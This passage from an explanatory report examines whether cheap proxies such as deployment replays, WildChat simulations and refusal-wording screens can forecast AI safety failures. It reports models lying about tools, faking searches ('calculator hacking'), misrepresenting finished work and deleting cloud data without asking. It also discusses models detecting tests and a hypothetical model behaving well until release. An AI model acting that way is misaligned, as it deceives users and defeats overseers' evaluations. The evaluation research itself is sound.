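| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, and nobody could have predicted that rise from GPT-5.2's record. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the prediction was about 21 times too low.

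Williams and colleagues note that the simulation beat "no change" on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because "no change" must be wrong by at least that factor on all 11. No one knows before release which behaviours will change that much, but a developer can see where the forecast differs greatly from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed greatly on eight behaviours, and the forecast was closer to the outcome on only four of them.

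The simulation may still be useful even though it didn't beat "no change" overall. The registered score was a likelihood measure that gives common behaviours the most weight. A twofold error on a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 answers counts about 100 times as much as a twofold error on one that occurs 3 times. Three behaviours therefore largely determined the result. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and it lost more on calculator hacking. With so few behaviours determining the result, p = 0.66 doesn't settle whether the simulation forecasts better than "no change".

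### Splitting the error into two parts

A replay can give a wrong forecast because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of deployment. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. If the rate of a behaviour in this replay differs from the rate in deployment, the difference can't come from the conversations, so it must come from the test environment.

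Suppose (the numbers are invented) that GPT-5.4 lies about tools in 100 of every 100,000 real answers. A replay on its own conversations gives 50, and a replay on GPT-5.2's conversations gives 75. The replay environment halves the estimate, and using the older conversations raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 75 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. An evaluator who saw only the final error would overestimate her test's accuracy.

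Differences between the replay environment and the live service caused most of the largest errors, including most of the miss on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main cause was that their replays ran on different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a more basic difficulty, because what a web search or a file system returns depends on the current state of the world.

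A proxy can therefore use real users' requests and still measure behaviour that has different causes from the behaviour it is meant to predict. A model's behaviour depends on its instructions, software and tools as well as on the conversation, so a replay that reproduces the browser inaccurately is unlikely to forecast browser misuse well. The finding also suggests checking the test setup first when such a proxy fails, because here the setup caused more error than the changes in the world that evaluators tend to worry about. A developer can measure the setup's error before release by replaying her current model on its own conversations.

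Changes in conversations had a small effect in this study, but that may not last. The study covered successive versions of one product over a few months, and Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence about a model with very different abilities, which people might use in new ways. They also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although changes to the system's instructions may have contributed. They suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

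For coding agents, the researchers tried to make the test environment more realistic. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used a coding agent, and had a language model simulate the tools' responses so that the unreleased model could not damage anything real. They then showed another model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from the session's date, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

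### Forecasts for later models

A forecast is of little use unless someone checks it. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, included forecasts from an experimental version of the simulation and warned that some had significant biases. One forecast was that about 56 of every 100,000 answers would break OpenAI's rules on harassment. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes, as its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI now forecast 8.6 harassing answers per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported no significant change from GPT-5.5 in that category, so most of the gap between 56 and 8.6 seems to come from how it measured harassment. A developer that wants to improve its method between releases could keep the old version running until it has scored that version's forecasts.

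The July report measures the environment's faithfulness by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. For harmful content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be due to chance. For misaligned behaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain.

It also describes a forecast about coding agents that later evidence supported. In simulated sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. Some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from staff use of an almost finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast required less extrapolation than one based only on the old model's sessions.

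### WildChat in place of private traffic

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, whose ranking of models agreed with Petri's, mainly asked whether outsiders could forecast failure rates from WildChat instead. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had each of five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure in these new replies with the rates in real use.

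The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. An outsider could therefore tell a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000, but could not reliably detect a doubling of the failure rate.

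As with the 0.91, much of the 0.65 may be due to some failures always being more common than others. Sheahan and Carroll avoided this problem by taking one kind of failure at a time and ranking the models by how often it occurred. The WildChat ranking and the real one had an average rank correlation of 0.57 across 18 kinds of failure. This is better evidence that WildChat provides information about the models themselves. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

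Forecast errors were about 37 times as large on six failures that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents as on the rest. The six were lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting finished work and promising to work in the background. A few very large errors probably explain much of that gap, since the average error across all the misaligned behaviours was only 3.6-fold.

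How well WildChat predicts a behaviour depends roughly on whether its conversations contain the situations that cause it. A model produces hateful content because of what a user asks for, and people made such requests in 2023 much as they do now. A model lies about a tool because a search has failed or a long task has gone wrong. Such situations are rare in WildChat, whose conversations are mostly short exchanges with models that had few or no tools. The boundary is not sharp, though, since WildChat conversations drew out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use.

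Outsiders also can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviours from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, as one might expect when the only sign that a model is unsure is in its reasoning.

### Evaluation awareness

Replaying real conversations also helps because models can often recognise an ordinary test, and this evaluation awareness may change how they behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. A test that it always recognises will show a misbehaviour rate of 0%. If it suspects a test in 5% of real conversations and 5% of replayed ones, the rate will be 0.95% in both.

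Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a session looked like a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that someone was testing the model's alignment and, separately, for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or judged.

| Setting | Looks like a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
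|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. Nearly every AIME problem looks like a test because it reads like an exam question, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about being judged while solving one, and it would have little reason to answer differently. It often did reason this way in the tests for scheming, and a separate monitor judged that such thoughts affected its decisions far more there than in real use. A change of behaviour in those tests would mislead an evaluator most.

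The rates for real and simulated conversations are close but not identical. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that models start to suspect they are being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in the simulation. If so, the lower rate in simulation is another sign that the simulated environment doesn't match the real one.

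Similar rates also don't prove that a model can't tell a replay from a real conversation. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged each session alone, and it could label 5% of each kind as tests yet still pick out the replay if it saw the two together. The coding study used that direct comparison, and the results have varied. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated session passed as the real one 42% of the time, so the judge could still sometimes tell them apart.

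Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions, which it may do less reliably in future. OpenAI reports that the chain of thought in its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reveals less about the model's behaviour than it did in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI designed the simulation, ran it, judged the replies and measured the outcomes. The public registration limits how far the researchers could adjust their forecasts afterwards, and they published the result that went against them. But nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison on the private conversations. Those conversations came only from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts, API use and anything with an attached file.

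The same judge graded the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study shows how well a replay predicts the judge's future verdicts, including its mistakes. This matters most when a new model is better at hiding deception than the old one. The judge would then find less deception in both the replays and real use, and the check after release would appear to confirm an improvement that had not happened.

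The study mostly concerns behaviours common enough to measure. In real use of GPT-5.4, the rarest of the 20 behaviours occurred about twice in 100,000 answers, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one.

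The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has similar limits. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurs 2.86 times in 100,000 conversations should appear about 20 times in that sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The search found nothing new for GPT-5.4, as they had predicted. Their evidence for the 10-appearance assumption is that the same kind of search, run afterwards on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking is only one behaviour, it was common, and the model made no great effort to hide it.

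Evaluators can find rare failures more easily by choosing conversations likely to provoke them, and can then correct for that choice when they estimate the failure rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. The approach requires knowing what kind of conversation provokes the failure, and it won't help if the failure depends on an ability that no earlier model had, since no old conversation would use it.

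For the most severe failures, there may also be no outcomes to compare with a forecast. OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reserves its highest severity level for harmful actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and it has assigned that level only in artificial tests. Forecasts of zero and of one in 10 million would both have been correct so far. Accurate forecasts about fabricated facts or hate can help to choose between the two only if severe failures happen for the same reasons as common ones, and the agreement between WildChat and Petri did not show whether they do.

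## Deciding which costly tests a proxy may replace

A proxy that is too weak to replace a costly test can still help a developer decide which models to test first. How much evidence she needs depends on what she does with the proxy's result, and especially on whether the costly test will still catch its mistakes. These are the main uses, roughly in order of the evidence they demand:

| Use | What the proxy must do | Main evidence needed |
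|---|---|---|
| Prompting a closer look | Raise an alarm more often for unsafe models than for safe ones | A few tested cases or a plausible mechanism |
| Ordering the queue for costly tests | Put most unsafe models near the front | A good AUC on cases like those in the queue |
| Ranking models | Put similar models in the right order | Agreement within model families and among equally capable models |
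| Estimating a rate | Get the scale right | Forecasts checked against outcomes, or costly labels to correct the estimate |
| Waiving the costly test | Rarely clear an unsafe model | Enough failures to measure sensitivity, held-out families and methods, and cases designed to separate proxy and target |

In the first use, a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary test, so almost any informative proxy will do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a sample policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. The risk is that a developer will treat a model that raised no alarm as safe, and so waive the costly test without the evidence needed to justify a waiver.

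A cheap test can set the order in which models get the costly one. If every model gets the costly test eventually, a bad order only causes delay. But if the budget runs out after 200 tests, the models at the back of the queue never get it.

In *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared a proxy calculation for choosing among supply-chain planning policies with a full simulation. The two identified the same best policy in 55.0% of cases. The proxy's choice cost no more than the best policy in 79.5% of cases, so many of the disagreements didn't matter. But some of its other choices cost much more, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the proxy could be used to set priorities for review but not to justify accepting a policy. The comparison favored the proxy, which used outcomes a planner would not know in advance.

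The reason a proxy predicts its target matters little when the developer still runs the costly test before making a final decision, but it matters a great deal when she uses the proxy instead. A proxy that is a random sample of the target should show any rise in the target's failure rate, but one that only shares a cause with the target may not, however much proxy data she collects. Before she waives the costly test based on the second kind of proxy, she needs evidence that the proxy and the target rarely give different results in the cases she will clear.

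She can also keep running the costly test, but less often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) used automated evaluations that could keep up with frequent releases, plus periodic deeper investigations to validate them.

### Screening 1,000 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and 50 of them are unsafe. Her proxy has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. She runs the costly test on the checkpoints the proxy flags and releases the rest.

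She then uses the same proxy on 1,000 checkpoints from a new model family, of which 50 are unsafe, as before. The specificity is still 0.8, but the sensitivity has fallen to 0.6, perhaps because checkpoints in this family can be unsafe in ways that don't affect what the proxy measures.

| | Unsafe and flagged | Safe but flagged | Total flagged | Total cleared | Unsafe but cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
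| Original family | 45 | 190 | 235 | 765 | 5 |
| New family | 30 | 190 | 220 | 780 | 20 |

The number of false passes has quadrupled, but the number of flagged checkpoints has fallen by only 15, because most flagged checkpoints are safe and the proxy treats those as it did before. The number flagged would typically vary by about 13 from one batch to the next even with an unchanged proxy, so the developer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

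If she looked at the results of the costly tests, she would see 30 unsafe checkpoints instead of 45, but she might reasonably conclude that the new family is safer. To tell whether the family is safer or the proxy is less sensitive, she has to run the costly test on some of the checkpoints that the proxy cleared.

A sensitivity of 0.6 is also possible without a new family, if she estimated the 0.9 from only ten failures.

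### When screening pays

Whether the developer should screen depends on how the cost of a false pass compares with the cost of a test. Let c be the cost of one costly test and L the loss from one false pass. For the original family, her options cost:

- **Testing everything:** 1,000c
- **Screening:** 235c + 5L
- **Testing nothing:** 50L

Screening is cheaper than testing everything when 5L is less than 765c, that is, when L is below 153c. It is cheaper than testing nothing when L is above 235c / 45, or about 5.2c. For the new family, screening is the cheapest option only when L is between 7.3c and 39c.

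The table gives the total cost for different values of L, with one costly test as the unit.

| Loss from one false pass | Test nothing | Screen, original family | Screen, new family | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 250 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 385 | 820 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 735 | 2,220 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 5,235 | 20,220 | 1,000 |

In the third row, screening costs about a quarter less than testing everything in the original family, but more than twice as much in the new one. The developer would still think she was saving money, because she would know that she had skipped 780 tests but not that she had released 20 unsafe checkpoints.

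If the proxy costs a tenth as much as the costly test, running it on every checkpoint adds 100c and lowers the upper limit on L for the original family from 153c to 133c.

She can also change the cutoff. Suppose a stricter cutoff raises the sensitivity to 0.98 and lowers the specificity to 0.5. The proxy would then flag 524 checkpoints and clear 476, of which one is unsafe. The total cost would be 524c + L, compared with 235c + 5L at the original cutoff, so the stricter cutoff is better whenever a false pass costs more than about 72 tests. This is true even though the proxy would give the wrong result for 476 checkpoints instead of 195.

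More generally, skipping the test for a cleared checkpoint makes sense only if

P(unsafe | cleared) × L < c

In the original family, this probability is 5 / 765, or about 0.65%. If the loss from a false pass equaled the cost of 10,000 tests, the probability would have to be below 0.01%. All this assumes that the costly test makes no mistakes and that losses add up. The second assumption is doubtful for a harm too severe to recover from.

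### Schultzberg's three-way rule

Schultzberg derives a rule with three outcomes for companies that change their products often. The company accepts a change if the proxy shows a large enough improvement, rejects it if the proxy shows a large enough decline, and otherwise runs the costly test, a live experiment on users. In his running example, a customer-support chatbot, the proxy is the share of replies that a judge considers correct, and the target is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within a week.

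The company first uses past changes to work out how effects on the proxy relate to effects on the target. If a new change moves the proxy by x points, the predicted effect on the target is

m(x) = μ_Y + (C / A) × (x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the proxy and the target, and C is the covariance between the true effects on the two. A is the variance of the observed proxy effects, including measurement noise. The actual effect on the target has variance v = V_Y − C² / A around this prediction, where V_Y is the variance of the true effects on the target.

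Schultzberg assumes that the effects and the noise follow normal distributions. To keep the chance of accepting a useless or harmful change below 10%, the company then needs a prediction at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero. Solving for x gives the threshold:

accept if x ≥ μ_S + (1.28 × √v − μ_Y) × A / C

In the example, past changes raised the proxy by 0.5 points and the target by 0.05 points on average. The true effects have variances of 4 and 0.09 and a squared correlation of 0.6, and the proxy's noise has a variance of 1. That gives:

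A = 4 + 1 = 5

C = √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465

√v = √(0.09 − 0.216 / 5) ≈ 0.216

threshold = 0.5 + (1.28 × 0.216 − 0.05) × 5 / 0.465 ≈ 2.94

The company accepts changes that raise the proxy by at least 2.94 points. The same calculation with −1.28 gives the threshold for rejection, which is a drop of at least 3.02 points. The company accepts about 14% of changes and rejects about 6%, so it can decide only about 20% of cases using the proxy alone, even though the proxy explains 60% of the variation in the target.

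The threshold depends heavily on how closely the proxy and the target are related:

| Squared correlation | Accept above | Accepted | Rejected | Sent to the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an excellent proxy, more than half of all changes still need the full test, because many have effects too close to zero for the proxy to determine their direction. Measuring the proxy more precisely also lowers the threshold. With a squared correlation of 0.6, halving the standard deviation of the noise lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

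The 10% limit applies to a change exactly at the threshold. Changes further above it are less likely to be useless or harmful, so only 4.9% of all accepted changes are. But a team that keeps adjusting a change until it barely passes will have a rate of useless or harmful changes closer to 10%.

These figures also depend on the company knowing the true averages and variances. In simulations with a 5% limit on the error rate, Schultzberg estimated these values from past changes. The error rate averaged below 5%, but it exceeded the limit for 20% of the rules based on 100 past changes and 6% of those based on 400.

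A record of past changes can also mislead because of how the company chose what to test. Suppose it ran live experiments only on changes that had done well on the proxy. Those changes differ less on the proxy, and the usual correction for noise can then subtract more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1. He gives a correction, but it requires knowing how the company chose which changes to test. AI developers may have the same problem if they run the costly evaluation only on models that looked promising on the cheap one.

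When Schultzberg applied the rule to the Upworthy headline experiments, every case went to the full test. The clarity ratings were almost unrelated to clicks, so the rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale.

The rule accepted no headlines, which is how it should behave with a poor proxy. But this result provides no evidence that the rule makes good decisions when it accepts changes. Schultzberg had set aside half of the outcome data to check accepted headlines, but with none to check, he never used it.

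### Adapting the rule to rare, severe harms

The three-way rule suits a company that makes many small changes and can reverse its mistakes. In the chatbot example, about 43% of changes are useless or harmful, so a 10% error rate is a large improvement. The typical harmful change lowers the share of solved problems by less than a percentage point. The rule limits how often the company accepts a harmful change, but not how harmful the change is. A change that makes the chatbot slightly ruder and one that makes it tend to sabotage its users' work would each count as one error.

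A developer worried about severe harm could use a stricter limit. If she allowed an error rate of one in 1,000 in the same example, the threshold would rise from 2.94 to about 7.15 points, and she would accept about one change in 700. She would also be relying on the normal distribution far from the average, where 200 past changes provide almost no evidence.

Severe failures are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. Most updates probably have no effect on whether a model sabotages its users, while a few might have a large one. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a hidden group of unusual changes caused the rule to exceed its 10% limit. If no past update caused the failure, the developer can't estimate the relationship. Schultzberg considers developing rules with weaker assumptions about distributions the most important open problem in this area.

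The developer could adapt the rule by using the proxy only to reject updates, with the same 10% limit, and giving every other update the costly test. Wrongly rejecting an update usually wastes only the work that went into it. In the example, the proxy would then settle only 6% of cases, but it could never cause a false pass.

She could also count failures directly instead of assuming a normal distribution. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases the proxy clears are unsafe, she would have to run the costly test on about 3,000 of them and find no failures. This assumes only that future cases come from the same population, but it requires so many costly tests that it would be worthwhile only for someone with many thousands of cases to screen.

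A third option is to choose a costly test whose result is less often zero. She could measure how much effort skilled testers need to provoke an act of sabotage, instead of counting such acts. Past updates would then differ on this measure, and she could estimate how it relates to the proxy. But she would also have to show that models that are easier to provoke are more likely to cause harm in real use.

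### The refusal-template screen

In his audit of compressed models, Kadadekar built a screen from the wording of refusals. Models often refuse in stock phrases, but in the compressed copies whose refusal rates fell the most, the remaining refusals began in more varied ways and tended to be longer.

The screen compares each copy with the original model on four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
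- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal

Kadadekar scaled the size of each change to between 0 and 1 and added up the results, giving more weight to features that correlated more strongly with loss of refusal. He classed copies that scored below 0.10 as low risk. A GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points, scored 0.43. The share of its refusals with the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 points, and its average refusal was 68 tokens longer.

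Of the 45 compressed copies, the screen flagged all ten in which refusal had fallen sharply while quality held up, and rated 23 as low risk. Because only ten copies were dangerous, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's sensitivity extends down to 72%. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 copies. When he left out one copy at a time and recalculated the weights and scaling from the rest, the screen again flagged all ten, but the features and cutoffs still came from the full set.

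A simpler rule, clearing every GGUF copy with four or more bits and testing the rest, would have done about as well. The developer would have cleared 22 copies without running any model and still caught the same ten. This rule also comes from looking at the results, so it may not work elsewhere. Still, the audit provides little evidence that the wording of refusals adds anything to what the developer already knows about how she compressed the model.

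The ten-out-of-ten result also covers only the copies that a quality check would probably have missed. Kadadekar's full protocol rejected 14 copies, including a four-bit GGUF copy that the simpler rule would have cleared.

The screen examines refusals directly, so what it measures is closer to what the target measures than a quality score is. The two still differ, because a copy of the model can keep its stock refusal phrases and comply anyway.

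### How much testing the screen saves

The screen needs each copy's answers to about 100 harmful requests, while the direct safety test in the audit has 468 prompts. For a flagged copy, the developer can reuse those 100 answers but still has to run the other 368 prompts. She saves those 368 only for the copies that the screen clears:

Prompts without the screen: 45 × 468 = 21,060

Prompts saved: 23 × 368 = 8,464, or about 40%

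The screen would save only around $9 in total, or about 40 cents for each copy it cleared. Based on Kadadekar's reported computing times, the direct safety test took roughly 0.6 hours on a graphics processor for each copy, including judging. At the $0.77 an hour he paid to rent hardware for the larger models, that is about 50 cents per copy.

None of the 23 cleared copies was among the ten dangerous ones. Even if they had been a fair test of the screen, up to 12% of the copies it clears could still be dangerous. At that rate, skipping the direct test on cleared copies would save money only if missing a dangerous copy cost less than about $3.50. At a rate of 1%, the limit would be about $40. Few developers would put the cost of missing a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests that low, so they should run the direct test on every copy.

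Kadadekar validated the screen only against the cheap test with an LLM judge. The screen would be more valuable if it replaced an expensive evaluation, such as having people read 3,000 answers from each copy. He recommends using it to decide which copies must undergo safety testing. He warns developers not to treat a low score as proof that a copy is safe, or to use his cutoffs on other kinds of model without recalibrating them.

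### The waiver in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, contains a similar waiver. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk unless they have already shown that a model is comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a company compares the model with another that already complies with the Code, using benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture.

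*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about these rules, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

Testing one model in place of related ones is reasonable for dangerous capabilities. Smaller models from the same family are usually less capable, so if the largest can't help a novice make a weapon, the others probably can't either. This approach is less convincing for behaviour. The ten dangerous copies in Kadadekar's audit had the same architecture and safety training as their originals, and similar or better quality scores, but they refused far fewer harmful requests.

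The strength of the waiver therefore depends on which benchmarks the company has to compare. A regulator could let the company rely on the largest model's results for dangerous capabilities but require it to test refusal directly in every model. If that test costs about as much as Kadadekar's, there is little reason to waive it.

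## Rechecking a proxy after it is in use

Once the developer skips the costly test for checkpoints that pass her proxy, she has results from that test only for the checkpoints the proxy flags. She can no longer count false passes, which do harm, though she can still count false alarms, which waste money.

The remaining tests can't make up for this. Under Schultzberg's three-way rule, for example, a company runs live experiments only on changes that score between the rejection and acceptance thresholds. It can use those experiments to estimate how the proxy relates to the target, but only by assuming that the relationship has the same form outside that range. Schultzberg proves that the remaining experiments are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 100% among the accepted changes.

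### Audit samples

The developer can recheck the cheap test by also running the costly one on a random sample of cleared checkpoints. If she instead picked the checkpoints that looked most suspicious, she might find more failures, but she couldn't tell how often cleared checkpoints are unsafe. The people who prepare the checkpoints also shouldn't know which ones she will audit, or they may take more care over those.

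In the screening example, 0.65% of the cleared checkpoints were unsafe in the original model family and 2.6% in the new one. If she audits 100 cleared checkpoints, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

Original family: 1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.48

New family: 1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

Finding no failures would be fairly good news, since that is about seven times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. She would learn very little from finding exactly one failure. That has a probability of 34% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one, so it is slight evidence that nothing has changed. Each failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 3.9, and each clean result multiplies them by about 0.98, so 70 clean results cancel out one failure.

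To tell the two rates apart, she needs a larger audit and a higher bar for raising an alarm:

| Checkpoints audited | Failures that raise an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 0.65% | Chance of an alarm at 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 or more | 48% | 93% |
| 100 | 2 or more | 14% | 73% |
| 200 | 4 or more | 4% | 76% |
| 360 | 6 or more | 3% | 90% |

An audit of 360 would cover almost half of the checkpoints that the proxy clears in a batch of 1,000. If she audited one in ten, she would need about five batches to reach 360, and at the higher rate she would release about 90 unsafe checkpoints in the meantime. She can shorten the delay by auditing more heavily where she expects trouble, such as in the first batches from a new family. When she combines the results, she has to weight each audited checkpoint to account for how likely she was to pick it.

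Smaller audits are enough when failures are common and the costly test gives a numerical score. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a company considers 150 changes in each period and accepts about 19 of them based on the proxy alone. From the seventh period on, very large improvements in the proxy are associated with worse outcomes, as might happen if engineers learned to optimize for the judge's score. The share of accepted changes that are useless or harmful rises from about 6% to 31%, although the acceptance rule was meant to keep it below 10%.

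A monitor that saw only the changes still going to live experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of the changes it accepted, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods, or about 27 audits. With these audits, it accepted 23 harmful changes per run after the problem began, compared with 59 without them.

Schultzberg also simulated a company that used the audit results only to refit its rule. It accepted fewer harmful changes than with no audits (31), but 36% of the changes it accepted were harmful. After the break, no rule based on the proxy alone could have kept that share below 21%. A company in this position has to go back to running the costly test.

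### Accelerated drug approval

An audit applies the costly test to a sample of cases. Accelerated approval, a procedure of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is meant to apply it to every case, but later. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to use this procedure to approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

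*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024, the FDA had converted 51 to regular approval, 16 were off the market and 23 were still waiting for confirmation. Trials had found longer survival for only 27 of the 90 uses and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown, often because the trials had no control group or were too recent. The true number that prolong life may therefore be higher than 27.

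The FDA's later checks often relied on proxies too. It converted 26 of the 51 uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints, without evidence that patients lived longer. In an earlier group of 46 cancer drugs, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) release *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

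Confirmation also tends to take longer for less effective drugs. For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that uses without a survival benefit spent an average of 36.4 months under accelerated approval, compared with 16.3 months for uses with one. Partly for this reason, 48% of the Medicare patients who got early access received drugs for uses with no survival benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* recommends that doctors and patients treat a late confirmation as a warning sign. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of 67 cancer drugs still under verification in the United States had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trial.

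The procedure has still done a lot of good. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life, though three of the 90 uses account for two thirds of that. Granting regular approval on surrogate measures from the start can also be worse than confirming a benefit late. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports the view that when the FDA does this, it removes the safeguard of a confirmatory trial.

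The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency has also said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial isn't feasible.

An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release a model based on a proxy result if the costly test had already begun. Permission would expire on a fixed date unless that test confirmed the result. To avoid the FDA's problem, the regulator would have to require the costly test itself, not a second proxy. A feasibility rule would be very hard to meet for harms such as weapons uplift, which nobody can test directly.

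The case for early release is also weaker for AI than for cancer drugs. A patient with few other options may reasonably accept an uncertain drug because she could benefit from it, but the people harmed by an unsafe model may gain nothing from its release. A developer also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also fail because developers choose or change models on the basis of its results. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms:

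- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the developer's favour. If she releases the checkpoint with the best refusal score, part of its lead is probably luck.
- **Extremal.** Selection leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that admit uncertainty more often may be more honest, but a model that hedges every answer tells its users nothing.
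- **Causal.** Someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't change the target. The developer could retrain a compressed copy on ordinary text until its quality score recovers, without repairing its refusals.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A model that wants to be released could recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

These forms differ in how easy they are to anticipate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in designing agents that are part of the world they act on, considers the regressional form the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score, and the extremal form harder to foresee, because behaviour changes sharply. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, so the adversarial form was still hypothetical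 for them. The paper warned that its results might not extend to models that could.

### Picking the best of many

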